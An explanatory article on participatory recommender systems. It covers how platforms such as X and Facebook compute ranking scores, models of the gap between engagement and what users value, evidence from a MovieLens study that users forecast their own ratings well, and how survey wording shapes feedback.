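# Participatory Recommender Systems: Using Direct Human Feedback to Match a Ranking's Score to What People Value

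## What a recommender maximises and how it can differ from what people value

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or films, for a particular person. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, so the list is already there when someone opens an app. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces the technique to the "collaborative filtering" systems of the 1990s. These systems look for patterns across many users (people who liked this also liked that), and they are now used in social media feeds, music and video services, news apps and online shops.

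An item's place in the list depends on its ranking score, which the system computes separately for each person. Most large platforms base this score mainly on predictions about behaviour, such as whether the person will click, like, reply or keep watching. In a participatory recommender system, the platform also asks people what they think of the items, or lets them say what they want, and uses their answers in the ranking. How much an answer can change the ranking depends on how the system computes the score.

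### From a thousand candidates to one list

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, describes how the system ranks posts in the second or so it takes the feed to load. The system first gathers more than a thousand posts. These include everything the person's friends, groups and pages have posted since the last login, plus some older posts that the person never saw or that have since started a conversation among friends. After checks for harmful or rule-breaking content, a small model cuts the pool to about 500 to limit the computation needed for the next step, in which larger neural networks predict several reactions to each post, such as a like or a comment. The system combines these predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it. It then adjusts the order for variety, so that the person doesn't see one video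 after another.

X, the former Twitter, follows the same steps of gathering, predicting, combining and re-ranking, and its method of combining is public. It was the first major platform to publish such a formula, in 2023, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out. In the description that X (2026) published with its newer code in May, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) takes in a user's recent history and outputs the probability of fifteen actions on each candidate post. Eleven are welcome, among them a like, a reply, a repost and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

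score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

Welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones have negative weights. The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company sets the weights as constants.

X released the actual weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). By then the model was predicting about sixty things. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not a count of what other people have done. Many people missed this and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. If a viewer has a 1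 in 10 chance of liking a post and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 and the possible report subtracts 0.234, so the post ranks lower for this viewer, and perhaps for nobody else.

The weights also change over time. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the weight on a like was 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

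Re-ranking then adjusts the scores. In the August code, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, while posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of theirs. Such adjustments are normal. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical core of a ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

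### Two clips and one weight

A small example shows how much hangs on the weights. A video service has two clips and one place at the top of the feed. It predicts that the user will watch clip A to the end with probability 0.8, and that clip A will satisfy the user (that the user would say so if asked) with probability 0.3. For clip B the figures are 0.5 and 0.7. Watching has a weight of 1 and satisfaction a weight of *w*:

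score of A = 0.8 + 0.3*w*

score of B = 0.5 + 0.7*w*

When *w* is zero, the service ranks by watching alone, and clip A leads clip B by 0.3. Each unit of *w* closes the gap by 0.4, so B overtakes A only when *w* exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. At *w* = 0.5, the user still gets clip A, which scores 0.95 to B's 0.85, even though the service has predicted the user's answer and counted it. The user gets clip B at *w* = 1, where it scores 1.2 and A scores 1.1.

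The threshold also depends on how good the predictions are. Platforms survey few users about few items, so they train a satisfaction model on those answers to predict the rest. Suppose the model is weak and its predictions are all close to the average, at 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. The difference in predicted satisfaction is then only 0.1, and *w* has to exceed 3 for B to rank first. A platform can therefore add predicted survey answers to its score and still show people almost the same feed as before.

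Survey answers can also affect the score through its weights. Facebook surveys people about whether a post was worth their time or an interaction meaningful, and Lada and colleagues write that it then considers which actions go with better answers. If people say that the posts they comment on are more worthwhile than the posts they merely like, Facebook can give predicted comments more weight. The answers then change the order of posts even though the sum has no term for satisfaction. None of the fifteen predictions in X's list from May concerns the answer to a question, although "not interested" comes close.

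### Modelled reward and human reward

The score in the example is a modelled reward, the estimate of an item's worth to a person that the system computes and maximises. The human reward is the item's actual worth to that person. Clip B's 0.7 is a modelled reward because it predicts someone's answer, and that answer, perhaps given in a hurry, may not reflect the clip's actual worth to them.

Human reward can mean satisfaction in the moment or judgement on reflection, and the two often differ. Someone may enjoy an hour of clips at midnight, say so truthfully in a survey right afterwards, and think the next morning that the hour was wasted. A system that perfectly predicted that survey answer would keep recommending the clips.

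People seem able to draw this distinction themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults on social media, participants clearly separated content that tends to draw engagement from content they thought an ideal feed should put first. They also weighed the balance of the whole feed, which a question about a single post cannot capture. But the study records concerns about what *other* people should see as well, so a reflective answer can be partly a civic opinion and not only a report of what is good for the person giving it.

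*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between X's ranking score and what users say they value. In the study, 715 X users filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic human values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then rated the posts in each user's two feeds on the same scale: the "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user chose, and the algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into "For You" than posts in line with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Users engage with what provokes them, and the system treats that engagement as a sign of interest. This is good evidence that the modelled reward departs from stated values, but weaker evidence about satisfaction, since a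 person who prizes humility may still be glad to have read a boastful post.

### What platforms can measure

Since nobody can observe human reward directly, platforms rely on several partial signals. Cunningham and colleagues sorted these into six kinds after a daylong workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms (plus former employees of one more), three universities and one institute. Much of what the participants reported rests on their companies' unpublished experiments, so outsiders cannot check it, though the paper presents public evidence where it exists.

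| Signal | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement signal | A user's action on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for an item that does not depend on the viewer | Informativeness, toxicity, spam |
| Item survey | A user's answer about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User survey | A user's answer about the platform as a whole, or about their own attitudes | Rating of today's experience |
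| User control | A setting or button that changes what comes later | Follow, mute, "see less like this" |
| Retention | A measure of users' active choice to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users |

Engagement signals, quality metrics and item surveys all concern individual items, so a system can predict them for each candidate and add the predictions to its score. Retention and user surveys concern a person over days or months, so platforms mostly use them to judge a whole ranking afterwards, often by comparing results with a holdout group of users who stay on the old version. A user control may act as a simple rule, such as hiding all posts from a muted author, or as another outcome to predict, as in X's formula.

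This makes "the platform maximises engagement" ambiguous, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things it might mean. A company has overall goals, such as revenue or daily active users. Its teams have targets for six to twelve months, which they measure against a holdout group. Engineers decide whether to launch a change from experiments that typically last a week or two. The ranking function maximises a sum of predictions, item by item. So a company can aim for retention while its ranking function maximises predicted clicks, on the assumption that clicks lead to retention. Participants found that assumption hard to verify in detail. Working out which weights would maximise long-term retention takes many large, long experiments, and the platforms have no agreed method.

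Algorithmic ranking does generally increase how much people use a platform. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, and those users spent less time on the platform and came back less often, with the effect lasting for months or years. In a 2020 experiment of this kind, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These results don't show whether users are better off with the ranking. People return to an app out of habit or because their friends are on it, so their return is weak evidence that they value what the ranking shows them.

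### Where the idea came from

In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon presented the problem to effective altruists, who look for the causes where work and money do the most good, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. They wrote that the big recommenders optimise for metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about", but gave no figure. In their view, a better system would serve what users would want to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate. It would also require little effort from users, because almost nobody used the detailed settings that Facebook already offered. One of their suggestions was to show users a monthly summary of how they had split their time between politics, sports, entertainment and education, with a simple way to enter the split they would prefer.

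They thought their strongest argument was that the work would carry over to aligning far more capable AI. They also tried to estimate the direct harm. Assuming that time on present-day recommenders is 1% worse than it could be, they calculated a loss of a million healthy years of life every year, though Vendrov expressed "very low confidence" that such numbers meant anything. In 2021 they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms to users and society was weak and speculative. The concession is fair, but it weakens the proposal less than one might think, because a metric can miss what people want without making them ill or radical.

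A year after the essay, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell examined how companies had repaired their recommenders in *What are you optimizing for?*, a short paper for a workshop on participatory machine learning. They found that staff commonly notice a problem such as clickbait, gather examples with human labels, train a classifier on them, and then use the classifier to change how much of that content people see. This had worked for a number of problems, but they objected that companies fixed them one at a time, often after they had become widespread, in a process that took months if not years. Fixing one problem could also cause another, as when a switch from maximising clicks to maximising time in the app reduces clickbait but encourages addiction. And because designers notice what affects them and their friends, the process favours the designers' own moral views.

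Under the heading "Participatory recommenders", the paper proposed that users help with the initial design, have more control over routine operation and get good ways to escalate new issues. It suggested going beyond surveys to continuing exchanges through which a system would learn a person's values. It also suggested showing people a summary of the past month's recommendations, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well the recommendations matched their goals. The paper tested none of these ideas, so it is best read as a research agenda.

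### Three degrees of participation

"Participation" now covers very different amounts of influence. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) reserve "participatory recommendation" for systems that users, creators and others affected by them design together with the engineers. Little current practice would qualify. The paper argues that users today mostly evaluate ideas that designers have already had, often only implicitly, through experiments on their behaviour.

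The most modest form of participation is answering questions. In the example of the two clips, the service predicts 0.3 and 0.7 from users' answers, but it chooses the question and sets *w*, which it may set at 0.1 without telling anyone. Each user has little influence, but that influence extends to other people's rankings because everyone's answers help train the same model.

Letting users steer their own feeds goes further, because they can adjust something like *w*. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set how much various values should count, and software reordered their feeds to match. The new order was uncorrelated with the order of the engagement feed, which shows only that the two orders differ, not that participants were happier with the new one. Someone else still decides which values users can adjust, and each user's settings change only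 their own feed.

The most demanding degree of participation is helping to set the rules for everyone, including what counts as a good item and how much that should count. In a food-donation project that Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell cite, drivers, donors, recipients and staff decided among themselves which trade-offs a matching system should make. Raters have a smaller share of this power, because their judgements of items affect what other people see. Setting rules for everyone also raises the question of who "everyone" includes, since a recommender can affect people who never open it, such as the residents of a quiet street that driving directions have filled with cars.

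## Why asking people should bring the score closer to what they value

Asking takes up users' time, so a platform needs some reason to expect that the answers will improve its ranking. The argument for asking has three premises:

1. Behaviour is a biased sign of what an item is worth to a person.
2. People know something about that worth that their behaviour does not show.
3. A ranking score that uses this knowledge serves people better over time.

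Large platforms have enough data to average out random noise in clicks and watch time, but more data doesn't remove bias from the score. Someone could accept that clicks are misleading and still see no point in asking people, since they may also be poor judges of their own enjoyment.

### One user, two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that misreads its users even though its only aim is to make them happy. It starts with the example of a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have done no harm.

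Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The deliberate self's preferences count as the person's real ones, so human reward here means judgement on reflection. The user goes through a stream of items one by one, and four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, while that self is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth away from the platform.
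- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first the deliberate self is interested, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the deliberate self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each item costs *W*, because it is now worth nothing and the user could be doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

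value of a session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length of a session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees that the user will stay too long, and if the session as a whole would have negative value, the user doesn't open the app.

Moreishness therefore makes sessions longer and less valuable. Take *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and let *p* rise:

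| Moreishness (*p*) | Length of session (items) | Value of session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured success by session length would see steady improvement until the user left. The longest session the user will still accept is at *p* = 10/11, where it lasts 15 items and is worth exactly zero to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. They compare it to people publicly deleting their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users.

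The platform could not have detected the problem from session length. Suppose it had instead found content that keeps the deliberate self interested for longer, so that *q* rises from 0.8 to 8/9 while *p* stays at zero. The session would again grow from five items to nine, but it would be worth 18, compared with 6 for the moreish content.

Moreish content is not always bad for the user. If the value of an item climbs from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the session's value first rises, from 10 to about 11.5 at *p* = 0.55, and then falls, reaching zero near *p* = 0.94. A longer session can also be less valuable when there is no impulsive self. A long series of instructional videos keeps people busy for longer than one short video that would have done the job. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it is either more moreish or holds interest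 for longer while giving less value per item. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to the best result for users.

The model explains how the bias can arise, but not how common it is. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Stray and colleagues cite research in which many people reported watching more television than they later endorsed. Both findings are consistent with a *p* above zero, but the social media experiments cannot isolate the effect of the ranking, because people who gave up a platform also gave up its arguments and notifications.

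*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) adds limited evidence from a simulation in which artificial users had both a habitual and a goal-directed way of choosing. A recommender that maximised engagement drove most of those who found its content addictive into compulsive use, while those who found little of it addictive drifted away from the platform. The researchers built the conflict between habits and goals into the users, so the result shows only that one recommender can affect different people very differently.

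### What it costs to steer by behaviour

Perhaps users could correct the bias themselves by engaging only with what they value. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculated the burden this would place on them. In the model, a user's deliberate self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the impulsive self determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises engagement and uses each acceptance or refusal to update its estimate of what kind of user it is serving.

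In one of Shirali's examples, a person opens a music app at work and wants calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the person would listen to the singer for 20 minutes and to calm music for 10. If the person accepts both every time, the algorithm gets more listening time from the singer, so it keeps offering those songs. To change that, the person must accept the singer less than half the time (10/20), and each refusal means giving up songs they would have enjoyed.

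When most other listeners want the singer, occasional refusals may not be enough, and this listener has to refuse outright. Say the singer's songs are worth 8 to the listener and calm music is worth 10. A refusal costs 8 now and gains 2 on every later recommendation, so it takes four later recommendations to win back the loss. In general, refusing pays only for a user who looks ahead by more than

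*r*(calm) / (*r*(calm) − *r*(singer))

recommendations, where *r* is the reward from each kind of music. Here the threshold is 10/2 = 5. If the singer's songs were worth 9, it would be 10. The better the tempting option is, the more patience it takes to get rid of it, and a listener with too little patience will keep accepting the singer.

Shirali then adds a button that the listener can press, with some effort, to show disinterest. If that effort is set at 1, the threshold in this example falls from 5 to 3.5. The listener still has to hold back, accepting the singer only about half the time, but no longer has to refuse every song. Without the button, the listener can show disinterest only by refusing songs they would enjoy.

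This is a good argument for asking, because an answer to a question can do what the button does. But the model assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm fully knows their strategies. How far real users choose their clicks with the algorithm in mind is a separate question. The model also assumes that people have something worth telling, which the second premise has to establish.

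### Do people know more than the data?

There are serious reasons to doubt that asking people will bring the score closer to what they value. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe a sceptical position they call the crowd view, which holds that predictions from many people's behaviour beat individual judgement, so a person's own forecast adds little. Among the research they draw on, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) found that statistical rules typically predict at least as well as clinicians, and Yeomans and colleagues (2019) found that a recommender predicted which jokes people would find funny better than their friends and family did.

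Psychologists have also found that people are bad at predicting their own feelings. They overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to events, and they mispredict how repetition will change their liking for something. Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2009 that people predicted their enjoyment of an event better when they knew only how a stranger had reacted to it than when they knew about the event itself. The participants believed that knowing about the event would help them more. Recommenders use a similar method on a huge scale when they predict one person's reaction from the reactions of similar people.

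The opposing view, which Chen and colleagues call the view of dispersed knowledge, goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 Hayek argued that much of the knowledge behind economic decisions is about particular circumstances and is scattered among individuals, so no central authority can collect it all. A film-goer may know that the trailer was dull, or that a trusted friend keeps talking about the film. A platform learns this only if the film-goer reports it.

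Much of the evidence for the crowd view comes from people predicting somebody else's reactions, such as a patient's or a friend's. Chen and colleagues tested people's predictions of their own. They describe the rating that member *i* gives film *m* as a sum of four parts:

*y*ᵢₘ = *q*ₘ + *μ*ᵢ + *τ*ᵢₘ + *ε*ᵢₘ

Here *q*ₘ is the film's common appeal, which every member's rating shares (it is unrelated to the *q* of the two-selves model). The term *μ*ᵢ is the member's generosity with stars, *τ*ᵢₘ is the personal match between the member and the film, and *ε*ᵢₘ is the noise in that particular rating, from sources such as the viewer's mood, the company that evening and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars.

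Nobody can predict the noise. A recommender with millions of ratings can estimate a well-known film's appeal and an active member's generosity very precisely. It can also estimate part of the match *τ*ᵢₘ from tastes already evident in the member's ratings. The two views differ on the rest of *τ*ᵢₘ and on whether people know it.

### 551 forecasts

The data come from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. Its members rate films from half a star to five stars. Between March 2023 and May 2024, prompts on the homepage also let members say whether they had seen particular films. Members who had not seen a film were also asked how they expected to rate it and how sure they were. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, but 3,200 of them made 26,020 distinct forecasts.

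Chen and colleagues could check a forecast only if the member later rated the film. They left out ratings entered within a day of the forecast, because most of these came within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched a film. They also left out films the member was known to have seen before. That left 551 forecasts from 277 members, with a median of 58 days between forecast and rating.

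They compared the forecasts with MovieLens's own predictions and with three models they trained themselves. Matrix factorisation gives each member and each film a list of numbers representing taste, and uses the two lists to predict how well they match. The item-neighbourhood model bases its prediction on how the member rated similar films. The "stack" combines all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member. The first two were trained on up to 33 million ratings, and all three used everything the member had rated up to the forecast.

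| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error (stars) | Pairs of a member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stack | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The members kept their advantage after Chen and colleagues accounted for how good each film is and how generously each member rates. When the researchers subtracted what the film's and the member's average ratings would predict, the members' forecasts correlated 0.63 with the remainder, against 0.47 for the best model.

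Members' forecasts added to what a platform could predict from the data it already holds. Adding them to all the machine information cut the mean squared error by 26%, from 0.921 to 0.685, on members the combined model had not been trained on. The gain also held when the researchers trained on earlier forecasts and tested on later ones. But adding all the machine information to a member's forecast and stated certainty brought no detectable gain. This is strong evidence against the pure crowd view.

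The last column of the table matters most for a ranking, and the members' lead is less certain there. To put one person's films in order, a recommender doesn't need to know how generous that person is, because generosity raises all of that person's ratings alike. Only 77 members had rated at least two films differently, and among them the members' lead of 5 to 8 percentage points over the trained models could be chance. Within each member's own ratings, the correlation was 0.50 for the members' forecasts and 0.48 for the stack. So the 26% gain probably overstates how much a list would improve. The members' lead over MovieLens's own predictions is clearer. Among films from the hundred that the site ranked highest for a member, the member's forecasts put 70% of pairs in the right order and the site's predictions put 56%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

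Members did best where the platform had little data. For the third of films with the fewest earlier ratings, their forecasts correlated 0.65 with the later rating, against 0.41 for matrix factorisation. For older and very popular films that the members had rated years before, the models did at least as well. The dispersed-knowledge view is therefore right about films with few ratings, where a platform most needs help, and the opposing view is right about the older and very popular ones.

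### Could the forecasts have come true by themselves?

Someone who has predicted that they will give a film four stars may later give it four stars to be consistent. If so, agreement between forecasts and ratings should fall as people forget their forecasts. Agreement was still 0.69 for ratings entered at least thirty days later, and 0.59 after six months, compared with 0.37 for matrix factorisation. But after ninety days the trained models ordered films better than the members did, though only 27 members remained in that comparison.

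Chen and colleagues also found 238 forecasts for films that the member had rated at least thirty days, and usually years, earlier and had apparently forgotten. These forecasts correlated 0.67 with the old ratings. The forecasts could not have influenced those ratings, so consistency cannot explain the correlation, though a trace of memory may have contributed to it.

Selection bias is harder to rule out. Members rated only about 2% of the films they had made forecasts for, and they were far more likely to rate those they expected to love (10.2% of the five-star forecasts, 0.6% of the one-star forecasts). When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of film that members seldom went on to rate, members' forecasts still led matrix factorisation, by 0.75 to 0.53. That correction works only if the researchers measured everything that mattered, and it provides little evidence about people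 less keen on films. MovieLens members are enthusiasts, and only a small minority of them answered the prompt.

People's answers may also be aspirational. They may say they want long documentaries because they would like to be the sort of person who watches them. The MovieLens forecasts show no sign that members generally overstated how much they would like films, since later ratings differed from the forecasts by only 0.02 stars on average. But those ratings were also self-reports, so a member who forecast four stars for a worthy film and later gave it four stars, both out of duty, would count as a perfect forecaster. People also probably have less reason to misrepresent their tastes when rating films than when answering questions about the news.

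### From knowledge to a better ranking

Even if people know something useful, the ranking improves only if the platform can use their answers. The two-selves model suggests that rough answers may be enough. In the example, moreish content and good content both lengthened the session to nine items, but the session with moreish content was worth 6 and the one with good content was worth 18, so the platform could distinguish them even with a noisy survey at the end.

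Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to learn what kind of content a platform has, and then deciding how far to trust engagement. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower the survey answers, the platform should rely on engagement less. A platform could also ask people how long they want to stay. If they want to see five items but see nine, the overrun is four items, which implies a *p* of 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this overrun, since the easiest way to do that is to have nobody use the app.

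The model also implies that companies have a business reason to ask users what they value. Choosing content only for session length leaves users close to quitting, so asking could help retain them as well as increase the value they get. This assumes that the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. If people open it out of habit, they may keep coming back even though it makes them worse off. Only long experiments can show which happens in practice.

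The MovieLens study does not test this step, because no forecast changed what anyone was recommended. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would randomise both whether a platform asks and whether it uses the answer. One of their findings suggests a practical difficulty for satisfaction models, which depend on answers about some items being informative about others. A member's forecast about a film added a lot to the machine information, but summaries of their earlier forecasts about other films, even similar ones, added nothing detectable. A better model might extract more from those earlier forecasts than the simple summaries used in the test.

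### Asking after reflection

The usual item survey collects quick reactions, which may come from the same impulses as clicks. Stray and colleagues therefore propose designing recommenders around "informed, deliberative, and perhaps retrospective" judgements. They point to arguments from AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics that such judgements are better than immediate ones, and note that some technology companies already use a version of the idea called "the regret test". Their monthly review would avoid the forecasting errors psychologists describe, because people would be judging experiences they had already had.

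Other work proposes similar targets but differs in whose judgement counts. Vendrov and Nixon's target is what people would want with more information and time, a judgement that nobody has actually made. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a policy paper, defines the goal as users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats users' own chosen settings as the best evidence where they exist, accepts predictions from surveys where they don't, and recommends external surveys of regret as a check. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, describes a scenario in which most people use recommenders trained for users' long-term endorsement.

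The Institute's definition includes the word "aspirations", which bears on the earlier worry. An engineer who wants to predict enjoyment will see an aspirational answer as an error, while the Institute sees an aspiration as part of what the system should serve. Better surveys won't settle this disagreement about what human reward is. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the ones that count. There is also a case for counting enjoyment in the moment, because a tired person who laughs at a silly comedy has got something out of it, even if they rate it poorly a month later.

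A single retrospective judgement of a month's use is also hard to trace to particular items, because the month may cover thousands of them. Like other user surveys, a monthly review is therefore better suited to checking a whole ranking, or to deciding how much weight to give quick answers, than to training the satisfaction model directly.

### The answer is a proxy too

People's reports of what they value contain errors, however carefully a platform asks. Chen and colleagues report that MovieLens members who rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart, gave it the same number of stars only 49% of the time. Some of the differences may reflect real changes of mind rather than errors. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who were shown a predicted rating moved their own rating towards it. If a platform shows its predictions before it collects ratings,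 those ratings will partly reflect the predictions.

Better measurement would also leave a philosophical gap between what people prefer and what is good for them. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) challenges the standard justification for recommenders, which treats satisfying people's preferences as the measure of their welfare. A person can want a video, enjoy it, and endorse it a month later without being better off for having seen it.

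## Which question to ask, whom to ask and what it costs

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-line questionnaire that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, shows at the bottom of the screen. It can appear once a user has watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point. The user sees "Are you satisfied with this video?" and can tap Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain while the video keeps playing. The Uncertain option reduces noise because people without a clear opinion don't have to pick a side. Each answer becomes a training example for the ranking model.

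Li and colleagues compared users' answers with their behaviour. Users who tapped "Dissatisfied" had engaged with that video less than they usually do, and users who tapped "Satisfied" had engaged more, so people were not tapping at random. But this agreement cannot show that the answers add any information beyond the behaviour data.

The seven-second rule makes sure that people have seen enough of a video to judge it, but someone who swipes away from a long video after three seconds never gets the question. The answers therefore leave out videos that people rejected at once, and a model's predictions for those videos are extrapolated from the ones people kept watching.

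### Five questions about one video

Kuaishou's question is one of several in use. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares three others at Meta, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each, collected in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Facebook has also used a question about a post's effect on the world.

| Question | Where | What the user judges |
|---|---|---|
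| "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Kuaishou | The experience of watching, at that moment |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Meta | The value of the video, looking back |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Meta | The fit between the video and the user's tastes |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | Meta | The user's own future behaviour |
| "Is this kind of post good for the world?" | Facebook | The effect on other people |

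Answers to the different questions are correlated but not interchangeable. Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each user's answers about one type of content and then correlated the averages. "Likely to return" correlated 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with "match your interests". It was closer to "worth your time" for motivational, educational and do-it-yourself videos (0.69, against 0.55 for "match your interests"), but closer to "match your interests" for celebrities, technology and fashion (0.65, against 0.51 for "worth your time"). A platform that swaps one question for another will therefore favour somewhat different videos.

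According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a good match to someone's interests depends on audio, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic. A keen cook may have no interest in a recipe shouted over loud music. A model that uses only the topic would wrongly predict interest, and the cook's answer would correct it.

"Likely to return" differs most from the others because it is a forecast of retention. Bakhshi and colleagues chose it for that reason and tested it against whether people came back the next day. It is a weaker measure of human reward, since people also come back out of habit. Seven of the eight people interviewed before the launch could reliably tell the question apart from the other two, so most users probably answer about returning rather than quality.

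Some problems do not come from any single item, so platforms also ask people about their broader experience. YouTube has asked whether the mix of videos on people's homepage that day included too many "clickbait" videos or too few from new topics and channels. Meta's TRIPS survey asked what people had experienced over the past seven days, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that such surveys can reveal harassment that a platform's classifiers miss, because whether a comment is harassment may depend on how the two people know each other.

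### How wording changes the answer

Platform staff at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said it was hard to get any answer but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it does not separate videos that were somewhat worth it from those that were very much worth it. A ranking needs that separation because most candidates near the top of a feed are at least acceptable. YouTube addressed this in one survey by making four of the five options positive: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". A mildly pleased viewer would then choose an option near the bottom of the scale.

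People also give high scores when they rush through a survey. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023), a study of star ratings for remote meetings, discarded responses given in less than four seconds to a two-question survey. The share of people giving five stars to both questions then fell by 14 percentage points, so a good part of the apparent enthusiasm came from people hurrying to finish.

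Workshop participants had often found that asking whether a post makes *you* angry gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would make *people* angry. Survey researchers have long used the indirect form because respondents admit more readily to other people's faults than to their own. For a recommender, though, the two versions measure different things. A user may enjoy a furious political post and still believe that it makes others angry, and the platform has to decide which of these should affect the post's ranking.

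Asking whether a post is "good for the world" goes further, since it leaves out the user's own enjoyment. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, were less often "good for the world" and more often "bad for the world" than the average post. The question evidently measures something that engagement does not.

Facebook's reasons for choosing that question are less reassuring. An internal document from 2020 describes it as "meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". Former employees have claimed that the company picked it because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention.

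If a company tries ten wordings of a survey question and keeps the one that agrees with its misinformation classifier, the agreement is a result of the selection and no evidence that users share the company's view. Demoting the posts the classifier flags may still be a good idea, and survey answers can carry information about accuracy even when the question wasn't chosen for that purpose. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But a platform that chooses its question to match its classifier is using people's answers to legitimise a decision they had little part in making.

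### Why chance picks the video

Platforms have used the words "see more" and "see less" both in surveys and on permanent buttons. Users choose when to tap a button, so the taps come mainly from the few people who use buttons, about the posts that provoked them. Organised groups can also report an opponent's posts in large numbers. Surveys are harder to game because the platform draws a small random sample of users and items, so nobody can arrange to be asked about a particular creator's video.

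Meta's surveys in the comparison appeared at random positions in the feed, whether the user had watched the video, engaged with it or skipped it. Kuaishou's rule excludes videos that users skipped quickly, so its sample is less random.

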